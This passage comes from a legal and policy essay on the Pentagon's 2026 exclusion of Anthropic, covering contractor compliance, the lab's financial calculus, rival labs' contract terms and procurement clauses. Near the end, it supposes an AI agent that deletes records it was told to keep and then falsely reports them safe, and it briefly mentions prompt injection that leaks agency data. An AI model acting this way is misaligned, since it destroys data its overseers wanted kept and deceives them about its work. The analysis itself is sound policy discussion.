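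Whether the company can honestly sign a certification depends on the wording. Once it has closed its accounts and checked its vendors, it can say that it no longer knowingly uses Claude on the Air Force contract, but it cannot promise that Claude wrote none of the simulator or that none of its suppliers used the tool. The sensible course is to describe the search and say what it could not check. The prime contractor may find that answer unsatisfactory, because it has its own certificate to sign. But signing a broader statement that the company doubts is a serious risk, because under the False Claims Act the government can recover triple damages from contractors that knowingly make false claims for payment.

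The company can easily replace the coding assistant, and the main uncertainty is whether it also has to replace the code already written. The Air Force laboratory's notice concerned "products and services provided by Anthropic", and the simulator is more naturally the company's own product. The government's courtroom concession about ordinary licensed copies of Claude also helps the company, but it concerned only Section 3252. The trade groups believed that the Section 4713 determination covered how a contractor builds its products. In their words, a company had to ask, "is Claude touching, in any way, anything we do to perform this contract?"

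The Department's stated fear gives it some reason to care about old code. If Anthropic could secretly corrupt a model, that model could write a hidden flaw into the contractor's Air Force simulator, and the flaw would remain after the contractor closed its Anthropic account. That risk would be a reason to review the code. Ordering the contractor to rewrite all of it would be hard to justify, since the Air Force can test the simulator the same way it tests software written without AI.

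It is also unclear whether the ban covers smaller uses. ACT asks about an engineer who pastes a faulty function into Claude, learns what is wrong and writes the correction herself. She used Claude to do the work, but none of the delivered code came from it. She has probably broken the ban if it covers every tool used in performing a contract, but not if it covers only what Anthropic supplies as a subcontractor.

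The flight-school version is unrelated business, so the company may keep using Claude for it. But because the two versions share code, a fix that Claude makes for the flight schools will also end up in the Air Force's copy. The company could split the program in two and maintain each half with different tools, at added cost every year, or it could tell its programmers to stop using Claude altogether.

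### Why companies do more than the law demands

Dropping Claude completely is probably cheaper for that company, even though nobody can lawfully require it. Another lab's coding assistant may be slightly worse, but the company could lose its largest customer if it misjudges the scope of the ban. But a business that has built its main product around Claude and earns little from defense work has good reason to read the rules closely and keep using Claude wherever they allow it.

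The Department's freedom to choose its contractors gives companies more reason to be cautious. Lin observed that the Department could enforce even the unlawful boycott by "quietly declining" to give future contracts to companies that ignored it. A company that loses a bid may never learn the real reason, and proving it in court would be slow and expensive. The government's concession that it could not order companies to cut all ties with Anthropic therefore reassured contractors less than it might have, because officials could still notice which companies did so.

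After Hegseth's post, several law firms also sent alerts suggesting that defense contractors might want to reconsider their relationship with Anthropic. Venable doubted the legal basis for the boycott but still warned that the government might tell companies to separate themselves from Anthropic in their commercial work too. This advice was reasonable at the time, because unnecessary caution would inconvenience a client, but ignoring a Defense Secretary's order could lose it a contract.

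ACT's members are mostly small businesses without legal departments, and they worried that customers would "assume the worst" to protect their own government work. Prime contractors have a similar incentive. They cannot inspect how every supplier writes code, so the easiest subcontract term is a promise not to use Claude at all. The ban can therefore broaden as it moves down the supply chain, even if no official decided to broaden it.

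Not all companies reacted this way. Harstrick said his firm's start-ups had backed away from using Claude for defense, which is roughly what the Department could demand under its narrower measures. Lin's March order probably also helped limit the damage, because customers could see that a court had found the boycott likely unlawful.

A later court victory cannot undo all the harm of exclusion. As ACT pointed out, nobody will reimburse a developer that has already rebuilt its product around another model, and it would have to pay again to switch back. The developer also has to consider that the government may designate a different lab next time. Seventeen former officials from both parties warned in October that the D.C. Circuit's ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*). ACT expects developers to respond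 by choosing older tools that are unlikely to attract official attention. More likely, many will keep using the best models but design their products so they can replace a model within days.

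## Can exclusion make a lab drop its safety limits?

Nine months after Hegseth's deadline, Anthropic still had not given up its two limits on military use. OpenAI, Google and xAI, its main American rivals, had all agreed to let the Defense Department use their models for any lawful purpose. Exclusion seems to have failed against Anthropic and may have influenced its rivals, though some of them had been loosening their rules on military work for years. Anthropic had also agreed to drop most of its own restrictions before Hegseth threatened it.

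### A lab's choice as an inequality

A lab under threat weighs what it would lose by refusing against what it would lose by giving in. In the simplest version, it concedes if

*p* × (*D* + *K* + *O*) > *C*

Here *D* is the lab's revenue from the government, *K* is its revenue from government contractors, and *O* is what it would lose elsewhere, for instance from a bank that no longer wants to be associated with it. *p* is the chance that the designation lasts. *C* is the loss from conceding, which includes staff who resign, customers who valued the limits, damage to the lab's reputation and the harm the lab expects from the use it had prohibited. That harm has no market price, but a lab that believes in its policy will count it.

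This version leaves out two things. Lawsuits take months and customers can leave in the meantime, so a lab that refuses loses some money even if it wins in court. The second omission is the chance, *q*, that officials leave the lab alone after it concedes. Conceding is useful only if they do, so the left side must also be multiplied by *q*. The government's lawyers later argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a model regardless of what its contract allowed, which suggests that *q* was well below 1.

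### Anthropic's figures in March

Anthropic's two-year, $200 million defense agreement was worth about $100 million a year at most. *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*, a Reuters report in The Standard, summarizes the much larger figures that the company's executives gave the California court. Thiyagu Ramasamy, the head of public sector, predicted an immediate loss of more than $150 million in annual recurring revenue from existing and expected Defense Department contracts. He had expected all public-sector customers together to bring in more than $500 million in annual revenue in 2026.

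Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, thought the company could lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and others that depend on the Department. After adjusting for how likely customers were to read the ban as broadly as possible, he estimated that the government's actions could reduce Anthropic's total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars".

The commercial chief, Paul Smith, described some of the losses outside government. He said talks with financial institutions over deals worth about $180 million combined had run into trouble, and a financial technology company had halved a $10 million contract, citing the "situation" with the Pentagon. These claims are specific enough to be credible, although a company asking a judge for emergency help has an incentive to estimate its losses high.

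In March, *Mantic Monday*, a column about prediction markets, put the chance of the designation lasting at 28 percent.

The table below is illustrative and doesn't estimate what Anthropic expected. It uses $3 billion for Rao's "multiple billions" and $20 billion for the "tens of billions" over several years that insiders mentioned to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The 80 percent used for a lab that expects to lose in court is arbitrary.

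| What the lab loses if the designation lasts | Assumed loss | Expected loss at 28% | Expected loss at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-sector sales for one year | $0.5 billion | $0.14 billion | $0.4 billion |
| Public-sector, contractor and other sales for one year | $3 billion | $0.84 billion | $2.4 billion |
| Direct and indirect contracts over several years | $20 billion | $5.6 billion | $16 billion |

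In the middle row, at 28 percent, Anthropic should have conceded only if it put the cost of conceding below $840 million. That is a little over 4 percent of a year's revenue at the rate of the first quarter of 2026, when Anthropic took in about $4.75 billion. A company could lose that much by alienating some of its customers or a few dozen of its best researchers.

The bottom-right figure is probably unrealistic, because a designation's chance of lasting and the damage it does are related. Hegseth's secondary boycott threatened the largest losses and had the weakest legal basis. The designation that survived in the D.C. Circuit covers only the Department and its supply chain.

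In the first days, Anthropic also risked losing its suppliers. Nvidia sells chips to both the military's suppliers and Anthropic, and Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) pointed out that Hegseth's post, taken at face value, would have forced Nvidia to stop selling to Anthropic. Without chips, Anthropic would have had no product, so the loss on the left side of the inequality would have been the whole company. Anthropic had to judge how likely its suppliers were to take the post literally before any court had ruled.

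A smaller lab could lose a much larger share of its revenue. Suppose a start-up has annual revenue of $100 million, including $10 million directly from the Department and $60 million from defense contractors. With the same 28 percent chance, its expected loss is about $20 million, or a fifth of its revenue. It may also run out of cash before a judge rules. Exclusion is therefore most effective against labs that specialize in defense, which are also the least likely to have strict limits.

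### What happened to the revenue

Anthropic's revenue was $11.6 billion in the second quarter and $17 billion in the third, according to the company's amended filing for its stock market listing (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Its revenue for the first nine months of the year was about $33 billion. The half billion dollars Ramasamy had expected from the public sector over the year is about 1.5 percent of that. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic took in $200 million, the full value of its defense agreement, in just over a day.

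For comparison, Anthropic estimated that price cuts in new model versions and contractual discounts reduced its revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million. That reduction, which came from ordinary competition, was more than the company had hoped to earn from the public sector in a year.

The designation may still have damaged Anthropic. Nobody knows how fast the company would have grown without it, and Lin had blocked the broadest measures by March 26, so Rao's forecast was never properly tested. Quartz's *After the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the AI startup sued* noted that Anthropic went on to pass $30 billion in revenue, but a company growing that fast could lose a billion dollars of business without outsiders noticing.

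Lost revenue also overstates the loss to a company that is short of computing power. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, which it blamed mainly on expensive computing capacity it had bought at short notice. When a customer leaves, such a company can use the freed capacity to serve someone else, or buy less capacity.

Anthropic treated the dispute as a continuing risk in the prospectus for its listing, telling investors that it "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions" from the President's order and the designation (Business Standard, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*, 2026). It also warned that customers might delay purchases, forgo them or demand extra contractual protection (Nolan, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). Companies list almost every imaginable danger in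 these documents to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warnings are weak evidence of how likely the losses are.

By September 30 Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, so it could afford to wait for an appeal. Its financial position was weaker in March, when Rao told the court that the government's actions would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise the money it needed.

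### What conceding would have cost

Much less data is available on the right side of the inequality. One precedent is from 2018, when thousands of Google employees protested Project Maven, a Defense Department program that used AI to analyze drone footage. Some resigned, and Google let the contract lapse. Anthropic was founded by people who had left OpenAI and recruits staff who care about AI safety, so it had reason to expect a reaction at least as strong if it dropped its safety limits.

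Refusing also brought Anthropic some business. Claude rose to the top of the free app chart in Apple's US store within days of the deadline. Consumer downloads are worth much less than corporate contracts, but they gave Anthropic evidence that some of the public approved.

Who controls a lab also matters, because the people who would lose money don't always make the decisions. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect a majority of the board. Once the company's shares are on the market, its seven founders will also hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most other shareholder matters. Investors who would rather have the defense contracts will find it hard to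 force a change of policy.

That structure does not guarantee that Anthropic will keep accepting losses for its principles. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the original prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) thought the company was "downplaying their willingness to pay real costs for safety" to look like a normal business. If he is right, future shareholders may be less patient than the current ones.

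The harm that Anthropic feared is the hardest part of *C* to assess, because it depends on what other labs do. If a rival will supply a model for mass surveillance, Anthropic's refusal may delay that surveillance or make it less effective, but won't prevent it. Semafor's *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* compared Anthropic to Apple, which refused to help the FBI break into an iPhone and never backed down. The FBI got in anyway, using existing flaws in Apple's code. Each lab that signs an "any lawful use" clause therefore weakens one of the reasons for the next lab to refuse. Other labs' decisions matter less to Anthropic's other concern. If Claude is too unreliable to control a weapon, Anthropic can avoid responsibility for its mistakes by refusing, whatever competitors sell.

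### The Department had something to lose too

A threat is more convincing if carrying it out would do little harm to whoever makes it. Claude had no competitor on the Department's classified systems at the time, and insiders told Axios that other models could take months to come close to its usefulness in warfare. Removing Claude in the middle of a war would therefore hurt the Department itself, and a negotiator at Anthropic could reasonably have doubted in February that Hegseth would do it.

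According to Fortune (2026), Michael said on the *All-In* podcast in March that a shocking realization of the Department's reliance on Anthropic led to the split. On this account, the Department wanted to stop relying on a single supplier, and the argument over the two limits made this urgent. That would explain why officials went ahead while a deal looked close, but not why they needed a designation, since a buyer that depends too much on one supplier can hire a second.

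Another possibility is that officials wanted the confrontation. Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) cited a source in mid-February who said senior defense officials had been frustrated with Anthropic for some time and welcomed the chance to have a public dispute. If so, their main audience was the other labs, and Anthropic's answer mattered less than the bargaining model assumes.

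### What Anthropic gave up and what it kept

Ordinary negotiation got the Department most of what it asked for, presumably because Anthropic wanted to keep a customer it valued.

The threat of exclusion had much less effect. In its March statement, issued after the designation, Anthropic still described its position as "two narrow exceptions" and was discussing how it could serve the Department while keeping them. It also offered to keep supplying its models at nominal cost during the transition.

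The two limits were narrow in practice. In June Amodei told Bloomberg that Anthropic did not know whether the military had used Claude in connection with a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, but that such a use would not have crossed its red lines. Claude could help people choose targets as long as people made the decision. Anthropic was therefore defending much less than people might have assumed from the public argument about autonomous weapons, which makes it more surprising that the two sides failed to agree.

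In a leaked staff memo, Amodei wrote that near the end of the talks the Department had offered to accept Anthropic's terms if Anthropic removed a phrase about analyzing "bulk acquired data", meaning the commercial records he worried about most. This is one side's account, written in anger, and the full drafts might show that the two sides were further apart. But the account fits Michael's remark on March 4 that they were very close. It also suggests that the surveillance limit was a bigger obstacle than the weapons limit.

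### The Responsible Scaling Policy

On February 24, the day of Hegseth's ultimatum, Anthropic published version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company removed the policy's best-known promise, in place since 2023, to pause the development of more powerful models if it could not first put adequate protections in place. The new version separated the steps Anthropic would take on its own from those it thought the whole industry should take, and moved the strictest protections into the second group. It also added regular public reports on the risks of Anthropic's models and a published list of safety goals.

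Many readers connected the two events. Anthropic gave other reasons for the change. It had hoped its policy would encourage other companies and governments to adopt similar rules, but governments had moved slowly. Its tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Some of the protections it had promised, such as security good enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model, might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping unilaterally would not help anyone if competitors were "blazing ahead". A source familiar with the matter told CNN that the revision was unrelated to the Pentagon talks.

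Anthropic's explanation is more plausible than the alternative. The Department had asked for a contract term about how the models could be used, and Hegseth had not complained about Anthropic's rules for releasing them, so weakening those rules would not have won the company a contract. A company also cannot rewrite a long technical policy in an afternoon. Anthropic has since made the same argument in the October prospectus, from which Mowshowitz concluded that the company would accept outside evaluators but would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did too.

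Federal policy may have contributed to the change even if the threat of exclusion played no role. The administration's hostility to AI regulation made it less likely that the government would impose Anthropic's rules on the company's rivals, and this was part of Anthropic's reasoning. Competition seems to have been the larger cause, and the company would have faced it under any Defense Secretary.

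### What the other labs signed

Axios reported that Pentagon officials insisted in negotiations with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI that the military be able to use the labs' models for "all lawful purposes".

xAI agreed first. News reports on February 23 said that Elon Musk's company had accepted the standard for classified work, and they mentioned no exceptions. OpenAI announced its agreement on the night of February 27 and later published some of the text. Google's came in April. It has not published the contract, but *The Information* reported several of the terms. On May 1 the Department announced that a larger group, including Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia and SpaceX, which by then owned xAI, would supply AI for lawful operational use on its classified networks.

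| Lab | General permission | Domestic surveillance | Autonomous weapons | The lab's own safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (its position in the failed talks) | Most uses | No mass surveillance of Americans, even if lawful | No weapons that select and engage targets without a human | Trained into the model; no access after delivery |
| OpenAI, February 27 | All lawful purposes | Must comply with listed laws and directives | Not where law or Department policy requires human control | OpenAI runs them itself, in the cloud, with cleared staff involved |
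| OpenAI, amended in March | Same | No intentional surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data | Same | Same; intelligence agencies such as the NSA need a new agreement |
| Google, as reported in April | Any lawful government purpose | "Should not be used" for mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight | Same wording | Google helps adjust filters at the government's request |
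| xAI, as reported in February | All lawful uses | No exception reported | No exception reported | Not public |

In its original form, OpenAI's contract mostly restated the law. The weapons term applies only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so the Department can narrow it by changing its own policy. Anthropic's limit would not have depended on Department policy. OpenAI's original surveillance term would have let the Department buy and analyze location records if no listed law prohibited it, the use Amodei had objected to.

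The March amendment came much closer to Anthropic's position. After several days of criticism from users and employees, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that the company had rushed the deal, and the two sides added a passage on surveillance that prohibits the deliberate tracking of Americans and explicitly covers commercially acquired personal data. Microsoft (2026), in a brief supporting Anthropic, gives March 2 as the date of OpenAI's page about the agreement.

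How much the amendment restricts is debatable. *Mantic Monday* described OpenAI's contract as "substantially similar" to the terms Anthropic had wanted, and took this as a sign that the Department's objection to Anthropic had never been about workability. Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in his leaked memo, but he wrote it before the amendment. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave room for surveillance that officials describe as incidental. The passage also begins by tying the restriction to applicable laws, so a government lawyer could argue that it adds nothing to them. On balance, though, the ban is a real restriction because it explicitly mentions purchased data, which is usually legal to buy.

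Google's reported wording is weaker. "Should not be used" reads more like guidance than a prohibition, and the limit applies only when appropriate human oversight is absent. The agreement also reportedly gives Google no right to veto lawful government decisions.

### Did the threat make them sign?

The timing of the deals is consistent with labs fearing exclusion. News of a possible supply-chain designation was public by February 16, a week before xAI's deal and eleven days before OpenAI's. Any lab negotiating after March 4 knew that Hegseth was willing to carry out the threat.

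But the labs had long been moving in this direction. OpenAI removed a general ban on military uses from its usage policy in January 2024. Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance in February 2025. The Department gave OpenAI an agreement worth up to $200 million in June 2025, and a month later gave Google and xAI agreements of the same size, alongside Anthropic's. The labs did not need to be threatened into any of this, because they wanted the business and many of their executives had come to believe that American companies should help the military.

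The threat of exclusion probably did not make xAI drop any limits, since there is no sign that it had wanted comparable ones. OpenAI had an obvious commercial reason to sign on February 27, when its main competitor for classified work was being pushed out, but it said it hoped to calm the dispute, and it publicly opposed the designation of Anthropic. Google's case is the most ambiguous, because it signed after seeing what had happened to Anthropic but had changed its principles more than a year earlier.

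Fear of exclusion does not easily explain the OpenAI amendment. Days after designating a company that had insisted on a surveillance limit, the Department gave a surveillance limit to that company's rival. OpenAI was under pressure from its own users and staff, and the Department badly needed to avoid losing a second supplier in the same week. Excluding one lab improves the bargaining position of those that remain, at least until the buyer has plenty of alternatives, as the Department did by May.

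The exclusion most likely affected other labs by changing how they negotiated. A lab that already leaned toward signing had less reason to hold out for firmer wording and more reason to describe its limits as restatements of existing law. That would weaken safety policy, even though no lab publicly abandoned a rule because of the exclusion. Testing this would require earlier drafts of each contract, and only OpenAI has published any of its contract text.

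### What a buyer can and cannot reach

A usage limit is the easiest safety policy for a customer to remove, because it exists only in the customer's contract with the lab. Once the lab deletes the clause, the customer may do what it prohibited.

Changing how a model behaves takes more work, because signing a clause does not remove a trained refusal. The Department would have had to get a different version of Claude, as it had already done with Claude Gov. Buyers can negotiate over this too, as Google's reported promise to adjust its filters shows. Filters are programs that check a model's inputs and outputs, so Google can change them for one customer without retraining the model. Changing the model itself is harder, and a lab may reasonably fear that teaching it to ignore one type of objection will make it less careful in general.

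A procurement official has almost no influence over a lab's release rules, because the lab decides whether a model is safe enough to release before there is a product to buy, and that decision affects all its customers. The government has other powers that do affect release. Business Standard reported that in June the Commerce Department imposed export restrictions on two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that Anthropic disabled them for every customer to be sure of complying. The government later lifted the restrictions, and Anthropic restored the models.

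That order immediately interrupted far more of Anthropic's business than the loss of its defense contracts did. Fortune (2026) suggested that OpenAI might now hesitate to release its next model for fear of losing billions in revenue to a similar order. A security weakness that Amazon's researchers found in Fable reportedly triggered the order, so the case is not evidence that officials were trying to change a usage policy. But a lab deciding whether to resist the Pentagon has to consider that other departments can do it more harm than the Pentagon can.

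### The Defense Production Act threat

Hegseth's alternative to exclusion was to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the President require companies to accept defense orders and fill them before other work. Willfully disobeying is a crime punishable by up to a $10,000 fine and a year in prison.

Officials had mostly used this power to obtain products that companies already sold, and it is doubtful that it covers what Hegseth wanted. Under the regulations, a supplier can generally reject an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that it had never sold Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons on any terms. The government could have answered that it wanted the same software and that only the contract would change. This argument would have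 been reasonably strong if the government wanted a contract clause removed, but much weaker if it wanted Anthropic to train a new model, which would be a different product.

Compulsion has a weakness as a way of getting a lab to agree, because a lab that expects an order has little reason to concede first. The military will use the model as it likes in either case, but a lab that obeys an order keeps the revenue and can tell its staff and customers that it had no choice. Compulsion can therefore get the government the use it wants without making the lab change its policy.

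Hegseth chose exclusion instead, probably because OpenAI was ready to take over and the Department therefore did not need to fight in court to keep an unwilling supplier. Compelling Anthropic would also have left the Department relying on a company it said it could not trust.

### Standard clauses

The government can also apply pressure less conspicuously, by putting the same term in every AI contract. Hegseth's January memorandum did this for the Defense Department's AI purchases. In March 2026 the General Services Administration proposed a similar clause for civilian agencies' AI contracts, which would give the government a license to use a system for "any lawful Government purpose".

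A standard clause needs no security finding and no notice to Congress, and it gives a company little to sue over. A lab that dislikes the clause can decline the sale. The lab then risks only *D* and part of *K*, because nobody has called it a danger to national security and its private customers have no reason to worry. Those amounts are small for a company of Anthropic's size, so the clause threatens any single lab less than a designation would.

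Exclusion could still have more influence over time, because it also makes conceding easier. When every competitor has signed the same terms, a lab that signs them attracts little attention, and its employees have no obviously better place to work. A new lab that wants government work may never write the limits into its usage policy, and no one would record that as a concession because there would be no earlier policy to compare it with.

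The General Services Administration's draft also went beyond usage limits. It would bar an AI system from refusing to produce an output or analysis because of the vendor's own discretionary policies. The ban would cover refusals trained into the model as well as the lab's contract terms. The company selling to the government would be responsible for compliance even if it only resells another firm's model, so a lab could face demands from a reseller, rather than an agency, to change its training. A large lab could maintain a separate government version, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov, but a small one might find it cheaper to remove the refusals for all users.

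## Can the same tools make a lab adopt safety policies?

In June 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA) removed the ban on refusals and the license for "any lawful Government purpose" from its draft, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. The final clause, issued in late September, requires companies to tell the government when they weaken a model's safety guardrails, whereas about seven months earlier the agency was trying to override labs' safety rules.

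The GSA's clause is a purchase condition. It sets requirements for a product and its seller, and a company that won't comply loses the sale. A government could instead declare a lab a supply-chain risk and exclude it until its safeguards improve. Exclusion threatens much greater harm to the lab, because it spreads to contractors and carries the stigma of a security finding. But it also requires legal grounds that officials don't need when they set purchase terms as an ordinary customer would.

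### What federal buyers have asked for

The Biden administration tried to promote AI safety through conditions on government purchases. In autumn 2024 its budget office told agencies to put terms on testing, documentation and incident reporting into contracts for AI that could affect people's rights or safety. President Trump revoked the executive order behind this policy on his first day back in office. In April 2025 his budget office replaced the purchasing rules, which had only just begun to apply to new contracts. The replacement kept some safety requirements for high-impact uses, such as testing before deployment, but put more weight on competition and buying American AI. The 2024 rules were in force too briefly to tell whether they would have changed any lab's behavior.

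Trump's own conditions mostly concern models' outputs. In July 2025 he signed the order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), budget director Vought's instructions for carrying it out, requires agencies to put two principles into every new contract for a large language model. "Truth-seeking" means the model should answer factual questions accurately and indicate uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means developers may not intentionally encode "partisan or ideological judgments" in its outputs, unless the user asked for them or can readily see them.

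Agencies also have to request four things from the vendor:

- the developer's acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which typically summarizes training, known risks and test results
- guides that help people use the model properly
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles

Large labs already publish most of this. The memorandum would give a developer with no usage policy a reason to write one, but it does not specify what the policy should allow or forbid.

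An agency can ask for more information if needed, including which outputs the model's filters block and how the company tests for political bias. Vought told agencies to make the relevant terms "material" to payment, so that they can terminate the contract for default if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. That label would also help the government use the False Claims Act to sue a vendor that lied. The memorandum is not binding for national security systems, and it expires in December 2027 unless the budget office decides otherwise. In May 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) told its contracting officers to build the requirements into their planning and solicitations.

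The GSA's clause, which took effect on October 19, has more provisions on safety. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), a contractor has seven days to report any change that materially reduces a model's guardrails or behavioral constraints. It must also report changes that make the model more biased, less truthful or less effective. The government can run its own tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and "other factors determined by the Government", and can suspend use of the model at any time. Contractors must also report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026).

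The reporting duty is probably the closest thing now in force to a federal purchase condition on AI safety policy, but it sets no minimum for guardrails. A lab whose model has weak guardrails has nothing to report unless it weakens them further. A lab that tightens its guardrails might also have to report the change if the model starts refusing useful work and its performance drops.

Wiley notes that the clause also overrides a contractor's conflicting terms of service. The March version would therefore have voided most usage limits. In the June draft, the government's license covered only the work described in the contract, so a usage limit would conflict only if it prohibited some of that work.

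The neutrality standard was the most disputed part of the June draft. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to the draft. The privacy group EPIC (2026) and three other organizations argued that nobody had explained how to measure "objectivity" or "historical accuracy", so officials could use the standard to make developers change their models for political reasons. The GSA then removed most of this language and asked only for "reasonable efforts" to make models accurate and objective. But the government can still choose its own methods to test for "unsolicited ideological content", so the groups' concern remains.

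### California's order

Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed his own purchasing order on March 30, less than four weeks after the Defense Department designated Anthropic. The State of California's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026) gave two state departments 120 days to recommend new certifications for vendors. A company would "attest to and explain" its safeguards against three kinds of misuse:

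1. Exploiting or distributing illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material.
2. Using models that display harmful bias, or that lack governance to reduce it.
3. Violating civil rights and liberties, including free speech, voting and protection from unlawful surveillance.

The order asks vendors to explain their policies rather than to meet a fixed standard. Its list is open-ended but does not mention the dangers that labs' release rules mostly address, such as help with biological weapons. Akin's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026) notes that the order lacks the force of law and does not tell agencies to reopen existing contracts. Its effect therefore depends on what agencies write into later contracts. Morgan Lewis' *California Executive Order Expands AI Oversight Through State Procurement* (2026) contrasts this approach with legal obligations that would apply to every company.

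Newsom also asked for changes to the rules on which contractors the state may reject, so that agencies would not contract with companies "judicially determined" to have unlawfully undermined privacy or civil liberties. A court would have to rule against a company before the state could exclude it on these grounds, a protection that neither Section 3252 nor Section 4713 offers.

The order also responds to federal blacklisting by requiring the state's chief information security officer to review any new federal supply-chain designation. If the officer finds it improper, the state will issue guidance so that its agencies can keep buying from the company. The federal designations never applied to a state's own purchases, so Bloomberg's *California AI Order’s Procurement Play Is a Regulation Shake-up*, a commentary, seems to overstate this clause's importance in calling it the most consequential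 in the order. The clause could still reassure a nervous state agency, and Cleary Gottlieb's *California Issues Executive Order on Procurement* suggests that California could become an alternative customer for a designated company.

Selling to both California and the federal government may be awkward. Cleary Gottlieb warns that companies will have to satisfy California's civil rights certification without conflicting with federal policy preferences. A federal agency can also ask a vendor to disclose changes it made to a model to comply with regulation from any "government other than the U.S. Federal Government", which, read literally, includes California.

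### Excluding a lab because its model is unsafe

A later administration could try to use Section 4713 against a lab whose safeguards are too weak rather than too strict. The D.C. Circuit has held that a supplier can be a supply-chain risk without having a bad motive, which would help the government's case, but how much would depend on what is wrong with the model.

The statute easily covers poor security. If a foreign intelligence service could break into a lab and alter its model, or hide instructions in a document that make the model leak an agency's data, even Judge Henderson's narrower reading would cover the risk. The argument would resemble the one against Kaspersky, except that the lab could fix the fault.

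A model that acts against its users is a harder case. Suppose an AI agent managing an agency's records deletes files it was told to keep, then reports that they are safe. The law does not treat the agent as a person, so the government has to identify someone who manipulated it, and the obvious candidate is the lab that trained it. Katsas apparently counted refusals the lab had not intended, and a court following him might count this behavior too. But he defined "manipulate" in terms of skillful control, and a lab whose model deceives its users has failed to control it. His ruling therefore covers a lab that deliberately restricts its model more clearly than one that has lost control of it.

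If the lab knew about the problem and hid it, all the judges' readings would probably allow an exclusion.

Section 4713 is poorly suited to preventing a model from helping a stranger build a weapon. Congress wrote it to protect the technology that agencies buy and the information on it, and a terrorist who gets help from a commercial chatbot has not interfered with any government system. A lawyer might stretch the statute by arguing that someone who tricks a model into helping has "manipulated" its operation, but the agency head would still have to explain how not buying the product reduces that risk. Some of the safety policies that matter most to the public are therefore the hardest to enforce with this statute.

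A careful official would want the following evidence:

1. Tests on the version the agency uses, or is about to buy, that other people can repeat.
2. The same tests on competing models, to show that the flaw is not one they all share.
3. The lab's answer, including whether it can fix the problem and how soon.
4. A reason why a milder measure would not work, such as refusing an update or limiting what the model can access.

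The last of these would be difficult for a civilian agency whose contract contains the GSA's clause. If the agency can already suspend a model at any time, it has a less intrusive measure readily available, at least for its own use.

The courts may not require this much evidence. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the government's record against Anthropic "slim", while the D.C. Circuit found "ample support" for excluding the company under Section 4713. If a few refusals and one dispute over an operation were enough, a few bad test results might be too. Most leading labs could then be vulnerable, because they publish test results that include their models' failures. If an administration based exclusions on these results, labs would have a reason to test less or publish less, which would make models harder to judge.

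An official who wanted a lab to improve would do better to go through the Federal Acquisition Security Council, which can use its notice to tell the lab what to fix before an exclusion harms it.

### Legal limits on regulating by contract

A President who sets conditions for contractors usually relies on the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949. Congress passed it to give the government an "economical and efficient" purchasing system, so a condition has to serve that purpose. In *AFL-CIO v. Kahn* (1979), the D.C. Circuit let President Carter deny large contracts to companies that did not comply with his wage and price guidelines. The court required a sufficiently close connection between the condition and economy or efficiency, and found one because the guidelines would probably hold down the government's own costs.

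Other courts were stricter in the vaccine cases. In 2021 President Biden required federal contractors' employees to get vaccinated against COVID-19. His lawyers argued that healthier workers would miss fewer days and finish government work on time. The Fifth, Sixth and Eleventh Circuits ruled against the mandate at an early stage, finding that he had probably exceeded his authority. Broadly, they thought the act let a President manage how the government buys, but not set health policy for everyone who works for a contractor. The Ninth Circuit disagreed, though it later vacated its decision because Biden had ended the mandate.

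A safety condition is legally secure as long as it concerns the product for sale. An agency that asks for test results on the model it is buying is checking quality, as any customer might. If the agency demands that the lab withhold a different model until that model passes a test, the condition starts to resemble the vaccine mandate, because it governs how the contractor runs the rest of its business. The government could reply that a lab that is careless with one model will be careless with the next one it sells to an agency. This argument has some force and would have its best chance in the D.C. Circuit, where *Kahn* is still the leading precedent.

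Preemption also prevents a government from using its purchases to regulate in a way that conflicts with a federal statute. In *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986), the state had refused to buy from companies that broke federal labor law three times in five years. The Supreme Court rejected Wisconsin's argument that it was acting as a customer, because the state was adding its own punishment for conduct that Congress had left to a federal board. But in 1993 the Court let a Massachusetts agency require a labor agreement on the project to clean up Boston Harbor, because a private owner might have wanted the same terms for a single job.

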